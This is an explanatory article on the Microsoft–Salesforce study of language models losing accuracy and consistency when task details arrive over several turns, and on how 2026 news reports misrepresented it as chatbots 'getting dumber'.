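# How the Microsoft–Salesforce study of long AI conversations became news that chatbots are "getting dumber"

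## What the study did: simulated conversations with fifteen language models

Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce gave language models the same tasks in two ways, once with every detail in the first message and once with the details spread over several messages, and compared the scores. In February 2026, news outlets in several countries, including Ukraine and Turkey, used the study to make the broader claim that chatbots were getting dumber from talking to people.

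### Weights, context and turns

A language model is a program trained on text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are products that combine a language model, which writes the replies, with a chat window, standing instructions and often extra tools.

A language model's reply depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and hold what the model has learned. The context is the text the model is given when it answers. In a chat, this is the standing instructions plus the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. When a user sends a fifth message, the software gives the model the first four messages and the four replies along with the new one, and the model computes a continuation.

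A conversation adds text to a model's context but doesn't change its weights, which the company is using to answer thousands of other people at the same time. If the replies get worse over an hour of muddled conversation, the likely cause is the accumulated text or chance. A new conversation starts without that text. Companies do change weights by training a model further, but that is a separate process that produces a new version of the model.

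A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. A single-turn task fits in one message, and a multi-turn task takes several. A request is underspecified if it leaves out details that the model needs to answer correctly. For example, "Write me a function that checks my account" leaves out what to check for. The user may supply that detail in a later message, which would complete the request.

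### The paper and its prize

The study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* ("LLM" stands for large language model), has four authors: Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research, and Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou of Salesforce Research. They posted a preprint in May 2025, nine months before the headlines. The final version appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning.

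Laban and colleagues started from a mismatch between how people use chatbots and how researchers test them. People often begin with an incomplete request and fill in the rest as they go. They point to an experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in which hired annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and managed it only 34% of the time. Most tests of language models state the whole task at once. Multi-turn tests did exist, but most were "episodic", meaning that each turn poses a small task that a grader can mark separately. Such tests can't show what happens when one answer depends on details spread over several messages. Because their tasks differ from single-turn ones, researchers also can't compare the two sets of scores directly.

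The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, which some reports call a best paper award. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, listed it on 23 April 2026 as one of two winners chosen from a longlist of 36. A fact sheet from ICLR (2026) names the same two winners and reports that the conference accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions. The project page for the study's code, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), uses the phrase "Best Paper Award". The February news reports came out before the award.

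The committee mainly praised the method. Kamath and colleagues called the experimental design exceptional and the setting closer to real use than most. They also noted that some had raised concerns about "dated models", but judged that the conclusions still held for the best current ones.

### Cutting an instruction into shards

For a fair comparison the researchers needed tasks that exist in both forms. They took single-turn test problems that others had published and cut each into pieces, which they call shards. One of their illustrations is a piece of school arithmetic about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with a sister. Jay makes 20 an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. In the single-turn form the model gets all of this together. The sharded form has five pieces, in substance these:

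1. How long until Jay is ready for the fight?
2. Jay's opponent is a sister.
3. Jay's speed is 20 snowballs an hour.
4. The target is 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, two of them melt.

The answer is five hours. Eight snowballs melt each hour, which leaves a net gain of 12 an hour, and 60 divided by 12 is 5. The sister doesn't affect the calculation. If the shards arrive in the order above, a model has nothing to calculate with after the first. After the fourth, it can reach a plausible answer of three hours, which is wrong because the melting hasn't been mentioned yet.

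Laban and colleagues also define the split formally. In slightly simplified notation, the content of a request q is C(q) = [g, (c₁, …, cₘ)], where g is the goal and the c's are the clarifications needed to work out the right answer. A set of shards s₁, …, sₖ is valid if it has the same content as q, s₁ states the goal, and s₂ to sₖ make sense in any order. The researchers also wanted as many shards as possible, each with a single piece of information, and as little rewording as possible.

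The researchers made the shards in four steps. First, a language model marked the separate pieces of information in each instruction, and the researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three. The model then reworded each piece into something a person might type in a chat and put the goal first. To check that no information had been lost, the researchers ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times with the shards joined into one message, and ten times with all but the first of the joined shards shuffled. They kept an instruction only if both joined versions scored at least 80% of what the original scored. Finally, two authors read every set of shards and edited or rejected it where necessary. The process took about three hours of human work per 100 instructions.

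Because of these filters, the results apply only to requests made up of several parts, not to simple questions such as what the capital of Peru is. HumanEval, a standard collection of 164 programming exercises, yielded only 45 usable sets because the other exercises were too simple to split far enough.

### Who plays the user and who grades

Software plays every part in the conversations. The model under test is the assistant. A second model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, plays the user on four of the six tasks. Grading is automatic too, and GPT-4o-mini does some of that work as well. A conversation runs like this:

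1. The simulated user sends the first shard.
2. The model under test replies in whatever way it likes.
3. GPT-4o-mini sorts the reply into one of seven types: an attempt at a full answer, a single clarifying question, a string of questions, a general discussion, a set of alternative answers for different cases, a refusal, or an empty reply.
4. If the reply is an attempt at an answer, GPT-4o-mini copies out the answer itself (a number, say, or a block of code), and a checking program built for that task scores it.
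5. A correct answer ends the conversation. Otherwise the simulated user replies with at most one more shard, and the loop repeats until none remain.

The simulated user has the complete set of shards and the conversation so far, and picks the shard that fits best. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the sensible reply is the shard that gives the number, 60. The prompt for this role describes a lazy, hurried person who gives short answers, volunteers little and never asks questions. The model under test is not told that more details will follow. Before the first message, it receives only what the task requires, such as the layout of a database or a list of available tools.

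The scoring favors multi-turn conversations. A conversation's score is the highest score of any answer in it, S = max(s₁, …, s_N), so a model given a task in five shards can have up to five tries, while a model given a single-turn task has one. A lucky guess made before the model has all the details counts as a success. Any drop in the multi-turn scores therefore occurs despite this advantage.

The two tasks without a GPT-4o-mini user are writing captions and writing summaries. In both, the model receives the material in instalments and writes a new version of its text at each turn.

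### Six tasks, fifteen models

Laban and colleagues chose tasks with established ways of scoring, three of them close to programming and three in ordinary language.

| Task | What the model has to write | Where the instructions come from | Number | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | HumanEval and LiveCodeBench | 100 | Passes the test cases or fails |
| Database | A query in SQL, the standard database language | Spider | 107 | Returns the same results as a reference query or fails |
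| Actions | Commands to other software, such as a music player | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 105 | Matches the reference commands in meaning or fails |
| Math | The answer to a school word problem | GSM8K | 103 | Equals the right number or fails |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a Wikipedia table | ToTTo | 120 | 0 to 100, by overlap with the wording of reference captions |
| Summary | A summary of 20 documents, with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 92 | 0 to 100, by coverage and accuracy of citation |

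A pass scores 100 and a failure scores 0, so that all six tasks share a scale. The counts add up to 627, which the researchers round to 600.

The fifteen models came from eight developers. Four were from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3), three from Meta (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout), two from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The other four were DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4, Cohere's Command-A and OLMo-2-13B from the research institute AI2. Two of the models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The models range from small ones that fit on a single computer to the best commercial ones of spring 2025. The most recent versions date from April of that year, which is why the prize committee remarked on the models' age.

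A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Laban and colleagues therefore ran every combination of model, instruction and condition ten times. With 600 instructions, fifteen models and three conditions, that would make about 270,000 conversations. They left Phi-4 and OLMo-2-13B out of the summary tasks, which were too long for those models, and report a total of more than 200,000. Hiring people to hold that many conversations would have been impractical, but they estimate that the simulations cost around $5,000, or roughly two cents each.

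The conversations were short. A typical instruction had three to five shards, so most conversations ran to a handful of messages, though the summaries had ten shards each and took longer. Every conversation stayed under 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and all tasks except the summaries typically fit within 8,000. Laban and colleagues stress that they were studying conversations of ordinary length, not how models handle very long texts.

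### FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED

The main experiment has three conditions, and the paper writes their names in capitals.

- In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in a single message.
- In CONCAT (short for "concatenated"), it gets all the shards in a single message, as a bulleted list.
- In SHARDED, it gets the shards one at a time, over several turns.

The main comparison is between FULL and SHARDED. But a lower SHARDED score could also mean that information was lost when the researchers split up the instructions, or that the chattier wording confused the models. CONCAT tests for both problems because it uses the same reworded shards, so either problem would lower its scores too. CONCAT scores barely fell, averaging 95.1% of the FULL score, while SHARDED scores were 39% below FULL. Rewording hurt the smallest models somewhat, but by much less than 39%.

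CONCAT is an imperfect control. Its scores are decent partly because the 80% filter had already removed instructions whose joined shards scored badly. This has little effect on the comparison, because all three conditions use the same remaining instructions. A smaller problem is that the simulated user lightly rewords each shard again before sending it, which doesn't happen in CONCAT. If that rewording often garbled the content, SHARDED scores would be lower for a reason unrelated to the timing of the details. The researchers' check on the simulation is relevant to this problem.

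In SHARDED, unlike in CONCAT, the details come late, there are more messages, and the context includes the model's own earlier replies. Any of these might cause the harm, and separating their effects takes experiments beyond the comparison with CONCAT.

### No people, and a fresh start every time

Each conversation was an exchange of text between two programs, with no people taking part. The test problems came from published collections, and Laban and colleagues edited the shards beforehand. They say they use the simulated user only to study how models behave, not to represent how users behave. The experiment varied when the information arrived, not how clever, polite or clear the user was. The results are therefore no evidence that contact with humans affects a model in a way that contact with a script would not.

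Each conversation also started with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers accessed most of the models through the developers' programming interfaces, many of them as fixed, dated versions (for GPT-4o, the version of 20 November 2024), and ran a few on their own machines. Every run of a model used the same weights and a new context, so if the model became confused in its ninth run, the tenth was unaffected. Consumer chatbots can differ here because they may retain memories from earlier conversations, as Grush (2026) describes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*.

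FULL and SHARDED are two ways of giving the same task to the same unchanged model, and the researchers could have run them in either order or at the same time. Any decline could only have happened over the few turns of a single conversation. "Getting dumber" is therefore an odd description of the experiment, because it implies that the model is worse than it used to be.

### How far to trust the simulation

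GPT-4o-mini played the user and did part of the grading, so its mistakes might account for some of the apparent failures. The simulated user could leave out half a shard, or the grading system could overlook a correct answer. Laban and colleagues read through a sample of SHARDED conversations to see how often this happened. They report errors in any one component in fewer than 5% of cases, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

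The detailed results are mostly reassuring. The simulated user revealed exactly one full shard about 96% of the time, which removes most of the concern about the second rewording. The sorting of replies into seven types was right about 95% of the time, and the extraction of answers 97%. Some errors were corrected during the conversation, for example when the simulated user fixed its own mistake a turn later. Overall, the researchers judged about 98% of the conversations valid. The paper gives three different figures for how many they read: "several hundred" in the main text, 200 in the appendix, and 100 in the caption of the results table. The study's own team also did the checking. Still, even an error rate several times higher wouldn't come close to explaining a 39% drop.

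A simulation can work as intended and still be unlike real life, and the authors are frank about this. They ask readers to treat the work as a "controlled underspecification stress test" and not as a measurement of what happens when real users chat. They list three main limits:

- The conversations are unlike natural ones. The goal is always clear from the first message, new information keeps coming, and by the last turn the model has everything it needs. Doling out one tiny detail at a time is unrealistic too, and possibly unfair to the models, though in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performance already fell when the details came in just two messages.
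- All the tasks are analytical, with answers that a program can score. Whether models get lost in the same way when they help with a short story or a wedding speech, the study can't tell.
- Everything was in English and in text. For readers of the Ukrainian and Turkish reports this is a real gap, because the study has no data on conversations in either language.

Laban and colleagues think their artificial setup is more likely to underestimate than exaggerate how often models get lost in everyday use. The simulated user always has a complete, solvable task and eventually reveals every detail unless the model solves the task first. Real people misunderstand technical terms, give up in frustration, or want something that can't be done. The generous scoring is another reason to think the figures are too low.

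That argument is reasonable, but it is a judgement, and there are reasons to doubt it. A real person who sees a model proceed on a wrong assumption will often say so immediately. The simulated user did this only rarely, and nothing in its prompt encouraged it. Many real requests also have fewer parts than the ones that passed the researchers' filters. A simulation without people can't show which of these effects is larger.

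## How the finding became a headline about AI getting dumber

Reporters covered the study in two waves. In May 2025, within weeks of the preprint, they wrote that chatbots were unreliable in long conversations. In February 2026, a second group of outlets presented the study as new, and some of them asked whether chatbots were getting dumber or said that they were. Several outlets in this second group based their articles on one another's, leaving out details as they did so.

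### May 2025: chatbots are "less reliable"

The Decoder, a news site about AI, published *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds* no later than 28 May 2025, when Library Learning Space (2025) reposted the text. The Decoder explained that the researchers had cut tasks into pieces to simulate how people talk to AI assistants, and reported an average performance drop of 39%.

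The Decoder also broke that drop into the study's two parts. Aptitude, the score a model reaches in its better runs at a task, fell by about 16%. Unreliability, the gap between a model's better and worse runs at the same task, rose by 112%. The headline matches this result fairly well, since most of the change was in reliability, but the phrase "in longer conversations" makes length sound like the cause. The article's first sentence adds the missing condition, that users reveal what they need step by step.

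Another headline from that month appeared on a blog's repost of an article, The Daily Pac's *LLMs Struggle with Real Conversations* (2025). The rest of the title refers to "a 39% Performance Drop in Multi-Turn Underspecified Tasks". "Real conversations" is wrong for an experiment without people, but this is the only headline in either wave that mentions the requests being incomplete.

Laban and colleagues had already described their result in plain language. In the abstract, which Microsoft reprints on the project page, they write that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". The February headlines replaced "lost" with "dumber", although getting lost doesn't imply that a model has become less intelligent or that it can't start again in a new conversation.

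### February 2026: chatbots "get dumber"

The new word, "dumber", appears in the headline of a Windows Central article by the technology reporter Kevin Okemwa, *Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk*. The headline also includes the phrases "a paired study with Salesforce" and "reliability tanks by 112% over 200,000 chats". The exact publication date is unclear, but the article was online by 23 February 2026, when a Ukrainian outlet cited it.

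Okemwa credits a site called NeuroNad with a "via", which reporters usually use to acknowledge where they came across a story. NeuroNad's wording is unknown, so "dumber" may have started there or at Windows Central.

The reason for the timing is unclear too. Windows Central described the work as "a new collaborative study", although the preprint was nine months old. The ICLR prize came later, so it can't explain the sudden interest. The delay mattered more than it would for most research, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer models by February 2026. Okemwa still introduced GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as among the most advanced models. The version numbers were the only hint that the experiment had tested chatbots from the previous spring.

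#### An article at odds with its headline

Further down, Okemwa contradicts the headline and gives a reasonable short account of the study. The gap in scores "doesn't mean that the model has miraculously become dumber", Okemwa writes, and consists of a 15% fall in aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. Okemwa then describes how models answer before the user has finished explaining and build on their first answer even if it was wrong.

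The headline and the text can just about be reconciled if the headline means that a chatbot's replies get worse during a chat and the text means that the underlying model stays the same. But a reader would need to know the difference between a model's weights and its context to see this, and the headline doesn't explain it. Someone who saw only the headline would have learned the opposite of what Okemwa wrote. At many outlets an editor writes the headline, so the two statements may well come from different people.

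The opening words, "Even Microsoft says", add some authority because Microsoft sells its own chatbot, Copilot, which makes the finding sound like an admission. But half of the paper's authors work at Salesforce, and the abstract describes the loss of aptitude, the closest thing in the study to intelligence, as "minor". The headline therefore attributes the smaller of the two effects to Microsoft and mentions the larger one only in its second half.

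#### A missing word and a role for the user

The abstract refers to "200,000+ simulated conversations", but Windows Central wrote that the researchers "analyzed 200,000+ AI conversations". The researchers generated the conversations for an experiment, but without the word "simulated", readers are likely to picture them going through records of people's chats. Okemwa strengthens that impression by writing that the tasks were broken into a "natural" conversation, whereas Laban and colleagues warn that their simulated conversations were not natural.

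Okemwa also recalls that in 2024 Microsoft answered unfavorable comparisons between Copilot and ChatGPT by suggesting that people weren't using Copilot as intended and wrote poor prompts. Okemwa says the new study "builds on this premise". That is wrong, since Laban and colleagues never compared skilled users with unskilled ones. The Decoder had also reported in May that they wanted developers to make models more reliable when instructions are incomplete. Okemwa, or possibly NeuroNad, added the idea that users are to blame for the decline.

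News stories about AI had also used the word "dumber" before, usually for models that had changed. DW asked in July 2023 whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and Okemwa asked a similar question in an earlier article. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reported on the effects of a "diet" of jokes and light posts in *Memes make AI 23% dumber*. Readers who remembered such stories would naturally have taken the new headline to mean that the models had changed.

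### The story reaches Ukraine

RBC-Ukraine, a news agency that publishes in Ukrainian, English and Russian, published "AI chatbots get dumber? Microsoft uncovers flaws in ChatGPT and Gemini" on Monday 23 February 2026 at 15:32. The wording of the Ukrainian headline is unknown.

RBC-Ukraine's article, like Windows Central's, is more careful than its headline. The question mark in the headline lets the outlet use "dumber" without asserting that chatbots are getting dumber, and the article never returns to the question or repeats the word. Its first sentence describes chatbots as less reliable and making more mistakes, and the photo caption refers to AI losing reliability in long conversations.

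But the shorter headline also dropped "The longer you talk to them", which had tied the decline to conversation. Without it, "AI chatbots get dumber?" could refer to any decline, including one in the products from one year to the next. The researchers tested fifteen models from eight developers, including Microsoft's own Phi-4, and, as The Decoder had reported, scores fell for all fifteen. The second half of the headline misleadingly suggests that Microsoft inspected two products from other companies and found faults in them.

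RBC-Ukraine also followed the study's findings with a section on military uses of AI, covering the Pentagon, the rivalry between the United States and China, and drones in Ukraine. None of this is connected to the experiment, though it may give readers a darker view of it.

#### TSN.ua and Novyny.live

Two more Ukrainian outlets, TSN.ua and Novyny.live, carried the story. This report relies on undated English summaries of their versions by the site 112.ua, so the English wording may be 112.ua's own.

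The TSN.ua version is 112.ua's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Make Twice as Many Errors in Extended Conversations*. The page's web address contains a Ukrainian headline in Latin letters, which translates roughly as "AI chatbots make 100% more errors in long conversations". This headline doesn't mention intelligence and attributes the errors to length. The summary goes further and describes "a clear correlation" in which longer interactions are more likely to produce wrong or misleading answers, but the study's main experiment didn't measure how errors grow with length. The summary also leaves out the models tested and instead gives market shares (over 80% of users for ChatGPT), which are irrelevant to the result.

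Novyny.live's version is 112.ua's *Why AI Chatbots Struggle in Long Conversations*. The Ukrainian headline in the web address is stronger. It says roughly that AIs with a high IQ are losing their ability, and then introduces an explanation of why chatbots work badly in long dialogues. The study didn't measure IQ, and "losing their ability" is close to "getting dumber". The English summary is less dramatic, gives the models' full names, and reports a loss of roughly 15% in "core capability" separately from the 112%.

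Neither summary traces the story further back than TSN.ua or Novyny.live, but the details give some clues:

- Both give a fall from 90% to 65% and replies that grew 20% to 300% longer, as Windows Central did. The Decoder had a fall from 90% to 51%, a figure that seems to treat the 39% as percentage points.
- Novyny.live has the same six models as Windows Central, in the same order.
- TSN.ua has the term "response inflation", which RBC-Ukraine used for what Windows Central called "answer bloat".

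Both stories most likely come from the Windows Central article, which TSN.ua may have picked up through RBC-Ukraine. They could instead share an earlier source, such as NeuroNad. Either way, the February coverage did not come from the more careful reporting in May.

How the story reached Turkey is harder to reconstruct. None of the articles in this chain mentions a Turkish outlet, and the wording of the Turkish headlines is unknown.

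#### Two later accounts

Other short accounts described the study accurately. On 2 March 2026, ypyl published *Microsoft Research and Salesforce Reveal Dialogue Reduces LLM Reliability*, a three-paragraph item on a personal news page. It gives the number of models, makes clear that the conversations were simulated, and states that the main problem is reliability, not intelligence. An undated AIgazine article presents the paper as new, like the others, but keeps the word "simulated".

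ypyl has the same fall from 90% to 65% as Windows Central, along with two details that Okemwa left out, the fifteen models and the simulation. So ypyl had either seen the paper or read some other account of it. The correct description was available at the time to anyone who looked one step further back.

### The headlines side by side

The table covers the outlets whose treatment of all four points is known. "Ability" and "consistency" refer to what the study calls aptitude and unreliability.

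| Outlet | Headline | Source credited | Conversations described as simulated? | Ability separate from consistency? | Paper dated to May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, May 2025 | "AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds" | The study | Yes | Yes | No, but "new" was correct |
| Windows Central, by 23 February 2026 | "Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk to them", followed by a line on the 112% | NeuroNad | No | Yes | No, "new" |
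| RBC-Ukraine, 23 February 2026 | "AI chatbots get dumber? Microsoft uncovers flaws in ChatGPT and Gemini" | Windows Central | No | Partly | No |
| 112.ua, undated | "Study Finds AI Chatbots Make Twice as Many Errors in Extended Conversations" | TSN.ua | No | No | No, "new" |
| 112.ua, undated | "Why AI Chatbots Struggle in Long Conversations: A Study on Performance Decline" | Novyny.live | No | Yes | No |
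| ypyl, 2 March 2026 | "Microsoft Research and Salesforce Reveal Dialogue Reduces LLM Reliability" | The study | Yes | Yes | No |

No headline here says outright that people make chatbots worse. Windows Central comes closest with "the longer you talk to them", which makes the reader part of the conversation but still gives length as the cause. The Decoder's headline and both 112.ua headlines also point to length, while ypyl's points to dialogue and RBC-Ukraine's gives no cause. A reader could easily take "the longer you talk to them" to mean that talking to people harms chatbots, especially without knowing that a program did the talking in the study.

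The paper's age was the most poorly reported detail. None of the later accounts in the table gives it, and two call the research new.

#### What the verbs imply

"Get dumber" implies that the chatbots were smarter earlier, but the experiment had no such earlier state. "Do worse" describes its result fairly, while "get worse" is doubtful. A student may do worse in an oral exam than in a written one without having become a worse student.

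The study counted only the best answer in each conversation, so another message could raise the score or leave it the same, but never lower it. The 39% gap therefore doesn't measure a decline even within a single conversation.

The Decoder's headline also used a verb of change, "become", but applied it to reliability and confined it to longer conversations. RBC-Ukraine wrote in its first sentence that chatbots "are becoming less reliable", a form that usually describes a trend in English, as in "summers are becoming hotter". Although the sentence goes on to mention extended dialogues, a hurried reader could take it to mean that this year's chatbots are less reliable than last year's, a comparison the researchers never made. 112.ua's summary of Novyny.live used "struggle", which describes a difficulty without implying that chatbots used to do better.

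Ukrainian and Turkish can each express "get dumber" in a single verb. Ukrainian *дурнішати* comes from the comparative of "stupid" and means "to become more stupid". Turkish *aptallaşmak* joins *aptal*, "stupid", to a suffix that means "become". Neither verb comes from a known headline about this study, but both are natural translations. Specifying that the change happens within a single conversation takes extra words, which are easy to cut from a headline.

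### Small losses in retelling

Most of the individual changes in the February articles are minor. They matter because they nearly all push the story in the same direction, from a weakness in one kind of conversation toward a general decline. The 112% shows this best. In the study it is the growth of the gap between a model's better and worse runs. The outlets turned it into several other things:

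- In the Windows Central headline, reliability "tanks by 112%", although nothing can fall by more than 100%. The article itself correctly has unreliability rising.
- 112.ua, summarizing Novyny.live, wrote of a 112% surge in "the rate of unreliable answers".
- ypyl, otherwise careful, wrote that "errors and failures" had increased by 112%.
- In 112.ua's summary of TSN.ua, the error rate "more than doubles", and the headline rounds this to twice as many errors.

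A measure of how much a model's results vary was thus reported as a count of its mistakes. The study's main figure, 39%, featured in the May coverage but not in the Windows Central article or any of the Ukrainian versions.

The term "aptitude" also changed in the coverage. Windows Central kept it but didn't explain it. RBC-Ukraine called it "overall task performance" and reported that it fell by only 15%, directly after reporting that accuracy had dropped from 90% to 65%. The two statements are consistent only if the 15% refers to the models' better runs, which a reader would have no way of knowing.

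The model names also got shorter. Windows Central listed GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while RBC-Ukraine listed GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. GPT-4 is a 2023 model that wasn't in the study. Dropping the other version numbers did more harm, because they were the only clue to the paper's age. A reader who follows AI closely might have recognized Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model from early 2025, but "Claude" alone sounds like the current version.

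Okemwa wrote that models use their own mistaken assumptions as "permanent context in the conversation". This is accurate, because earlier replies stay in the context until the conversation ends. RBC-Ukraine shortened the phrase to "permanent context", which makes it sound as if the errors stay with the model for good.

The paper gradually disappeared from the coverage. Windows Central mentioned "a research paper" but gave neither its title nor its authors. RBC-Ukraine described the study as "published by Windows Central", so a reader checking it would have looked for a news article. By then NeuroNad was no longer credited, and 112.ua credited only TSN.ua and Novyny.live. Each outlet named the one before it, which is honest practice, but after three or four retellings none cited the research.

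Some of the coverage also left out the practical advice. In May 2025 The Decoder reported that the researchers recommend starting a new chat when one goes wrong, if possible with a summary of everything the task requires. ypyl passed on a related tip, to put the whole request in one message. Windows Central ended with a warning about relying on AI for web searches and asked readers what worried them most about chatbots. Neither RBC-Ukraine nor the two 112.ua summaries mentioned opening a new chat.

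## What "dumber" hides: average score, best case and consistency

Laban and colleagues measured average performance, aptitude and unreliability. "Dumber" suggests that models lost some general intelligence, which the study did not measure. When the details of a task came in pieces, the three measures changed by very different amounts, and much of the confusion in the news reports comes from mixing them up.

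### Three measures from the same ten runs

Suppose a model writes ten captions for the same table, and they score 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 65. The average performance is the mean, 42.5. The 90th percentile is 60.5, and about nine in ten runs score at or below it. The 10th percentile is 24.5, and about one in ten runs score at or below it. Laban and colleagues call the 90th percentile the model's aptitude for that task, and the gap between the two percentiles, here 36 points, its unreliability.

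In symbols, if N runs of a task get the scores S₁ to S_N:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile
- Reliability: R = 100 − U

In the main experiment, N is 10. The researchers calculate each measure separately for each task, then average across tasks, so a model that always solves easy tasks and never solves hard ones doesn't count as unreliable.

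"Reliability" here means only that the runs turn out alike, so a model that fails a task ten times out of ten has a perfect reliability of 100.

### Results for the fifteen models

The first number in each cell is for FULL (the whole task in one message) and the second is for SHARDED (one detail at a time). The averages are plain means of the task scores in the paper's main results table. The other columns come from the paper's reliability chart.

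| Model | Average performance | Aptitude (90th percentile) | 10th percentile | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 25 | 65 → 59 | 16 → 3 | 49 → 56 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 45 → 21 | 67 → 50 | 20 → 2 | 47 → 48 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 55 → 31 | 68 → 54 | 39 → 9 | 29 → 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 → 38 | 75 → 62 | 55 → 13 | 20 → 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 → 42 | 73 → 65 | 58 → 18 | 14 → 47 |
| Phi-4 | 67 → 36 | 81 → 70 | 42 → 7 | 39 → 63 |
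| Command-A | 68 → 42 | 76 → 62 | 59 → 19 | 17 → 44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68 → 41 | 74 → 65 | 61 → 17 | 13 → 48 |
| o3 | 70 → 43 | 79 → 68 | 58 → 18 | 21 → 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71 → 44 | 80 → 66 | 60 → 18 | 21 → 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 → 42 | 78 → 65 | 63 → 14 | 15 → 51 |
| GPT-4o | 73 → 45 | 80 → 66 | 59 → 18 | 22 → 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 → 48 | 82 → 74 | 63 → 19 | 19 → 55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 → 49 | 82 → 71 | 68 → 24 | 14 → 47 |
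| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 → 47 | 83 → 71 | 70 → 20 | 13 → 50 |
| Mean | 66.5 → 39.6 | 76.2 → 64.5 | 52.7 → 14.6 | 23.5 → 49.9 |

Average performance fell for every model on every task, and the mean relative drop was 39%, against about 5% in CONCAT.

Aptitude fell by about 12 points, or 15%, the figure in the February news reports and in the illustration on the paper's first page. Laban and colleagues give 16% in the text, and the final ICLR version still contains both numbers. The per-model values in the table work out to a drop of slightly more than 15%, so the press figure is sound.

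Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of scores across runs of a task, rose from 23.5 to 49.9, the widely quoted 112% increase. Laban and colleagues loosely describe the 49.9 as an average gap of "50 percent points" between the best and worst runs of a task.

The 10th percentile fell the most, by 38 points, while the average fell by 27 and aptitude by 12. Neither the paper nor the press gives a separate percentage for the 10th percentile. Unreliability can rise because good runs get better or bad runs get worse. Here, the bad runs got much worse, while the good ones declined slightly.

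The rise in unreliability varied widely between models. OLMo's unreliability hardly changed, because the model was already very inconsistent when it had the whole task in one message, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's nearly quadrupled. The 112% figure compares the mean unreliability of all fifteen models in SHARDED with their mean in FULL. Averaging each model's own percentage rise, which is closer to how the researchers got the 39%, gives a rise of about 150%.

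In FULL, where the models got everything in one message, the more capable models were usually also more consistent, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the steadiest. They lost that advantage in SHARDED, where unreliability was between 44 and 63 for all fifteen models. Laban and colleagues ask developers to get it below 15 in conversations of this kind. Four models were below 15 in FULL, but none came close in SHARDED.

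### Why 39%, 35%, 25 points and "90% to 65%" all circulate

The 39% is an average of relative drops. GPT-4.1, for example, kept 75% of its FULL score on the Code tasks, 49% on Database, 66% on Actions, 52% on Data-to-text, 77% on Math and 50% on Summary. The mean of those six is 62%, a drop of 38%. The researchers calculated the drop this way for each of the fifteen models, and those drops average 39%.

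This method weights every task equally, even when the scores on it are low. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries scored 11.6 in FULL and 1.6 in SHARDED, a difference of only ten points that counts as an 86% drop in the average.

The 35% comes from the caption of the first figure in the May 2025 preprint, whose abstract has 39%. Laban and colleagues didn't explain the difference, and they changed the caption to 39% in the ICLR version. The 35% may have been left over from an earlier draft. It could also be a drop in points, because the average over all fifteen models on the four pass-or-fail tasks falls by 35, from 84 to 49.

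"25 points" and "90% to 65%" come from a single claim about the models in general, which appears in the introduction to both versions of the paper. The claim doesn't fit the results. A fall from 90 to 65 is a relative drop of 28%, not 39%. A 39% drop from 90 would end at 55, not the 65 in the introduction or the 51 that The Decoder printed. The mean over all models and tasks fell by 27 points, close to the claimed 25, but it fell from 66.5, not 90.

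A starting level of 90 is too high for the six tasks together because two of them are scored very strictly. Captions get points for matching the wording of reference captions, so even a good caption can score well below 100. The best model averaged 55 on captions and 31 on summaries. An average that includes those scores isn't a percentage of correct answers, although some news reports treated it as one.

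#### Did GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fall from 90% to 65%?

Windows Central attributed the 90% and 65% figures to these two models by name. The paper doesn't, although it mentions Gemini 2.5 Pro in the next sentence as an example of a leading model that also got worse. The two models' results, again from FULL to SHARDED, are as follows.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 97 → 73 | 97 → 68 |
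| Database | 93 → 46 | 97 → 44 |
| Actions | 95 → 63 | 98 → 36 |
| Math | 92 → 71 | 90 → 64 |
| Mean of the four pass-or-fail tasks | 94 → 63 | 96 → 53 |
| Data-to-text | 55 → 29 | 55 → 46 |
| Summary | 27 → 13 | 31 → 25 |
| Mean of all six tasks | 76 → 49 | 78 → 47 |

The claim is roughly right for GPT-4.1 if it refers only to the pass-or-fail tasks. It overstates how well Gemini 2.5 Pro did on them, since that model got barely more than half right when the details came in pieces. On all six tasks combined, neither model starts near 90 or ends near 65.

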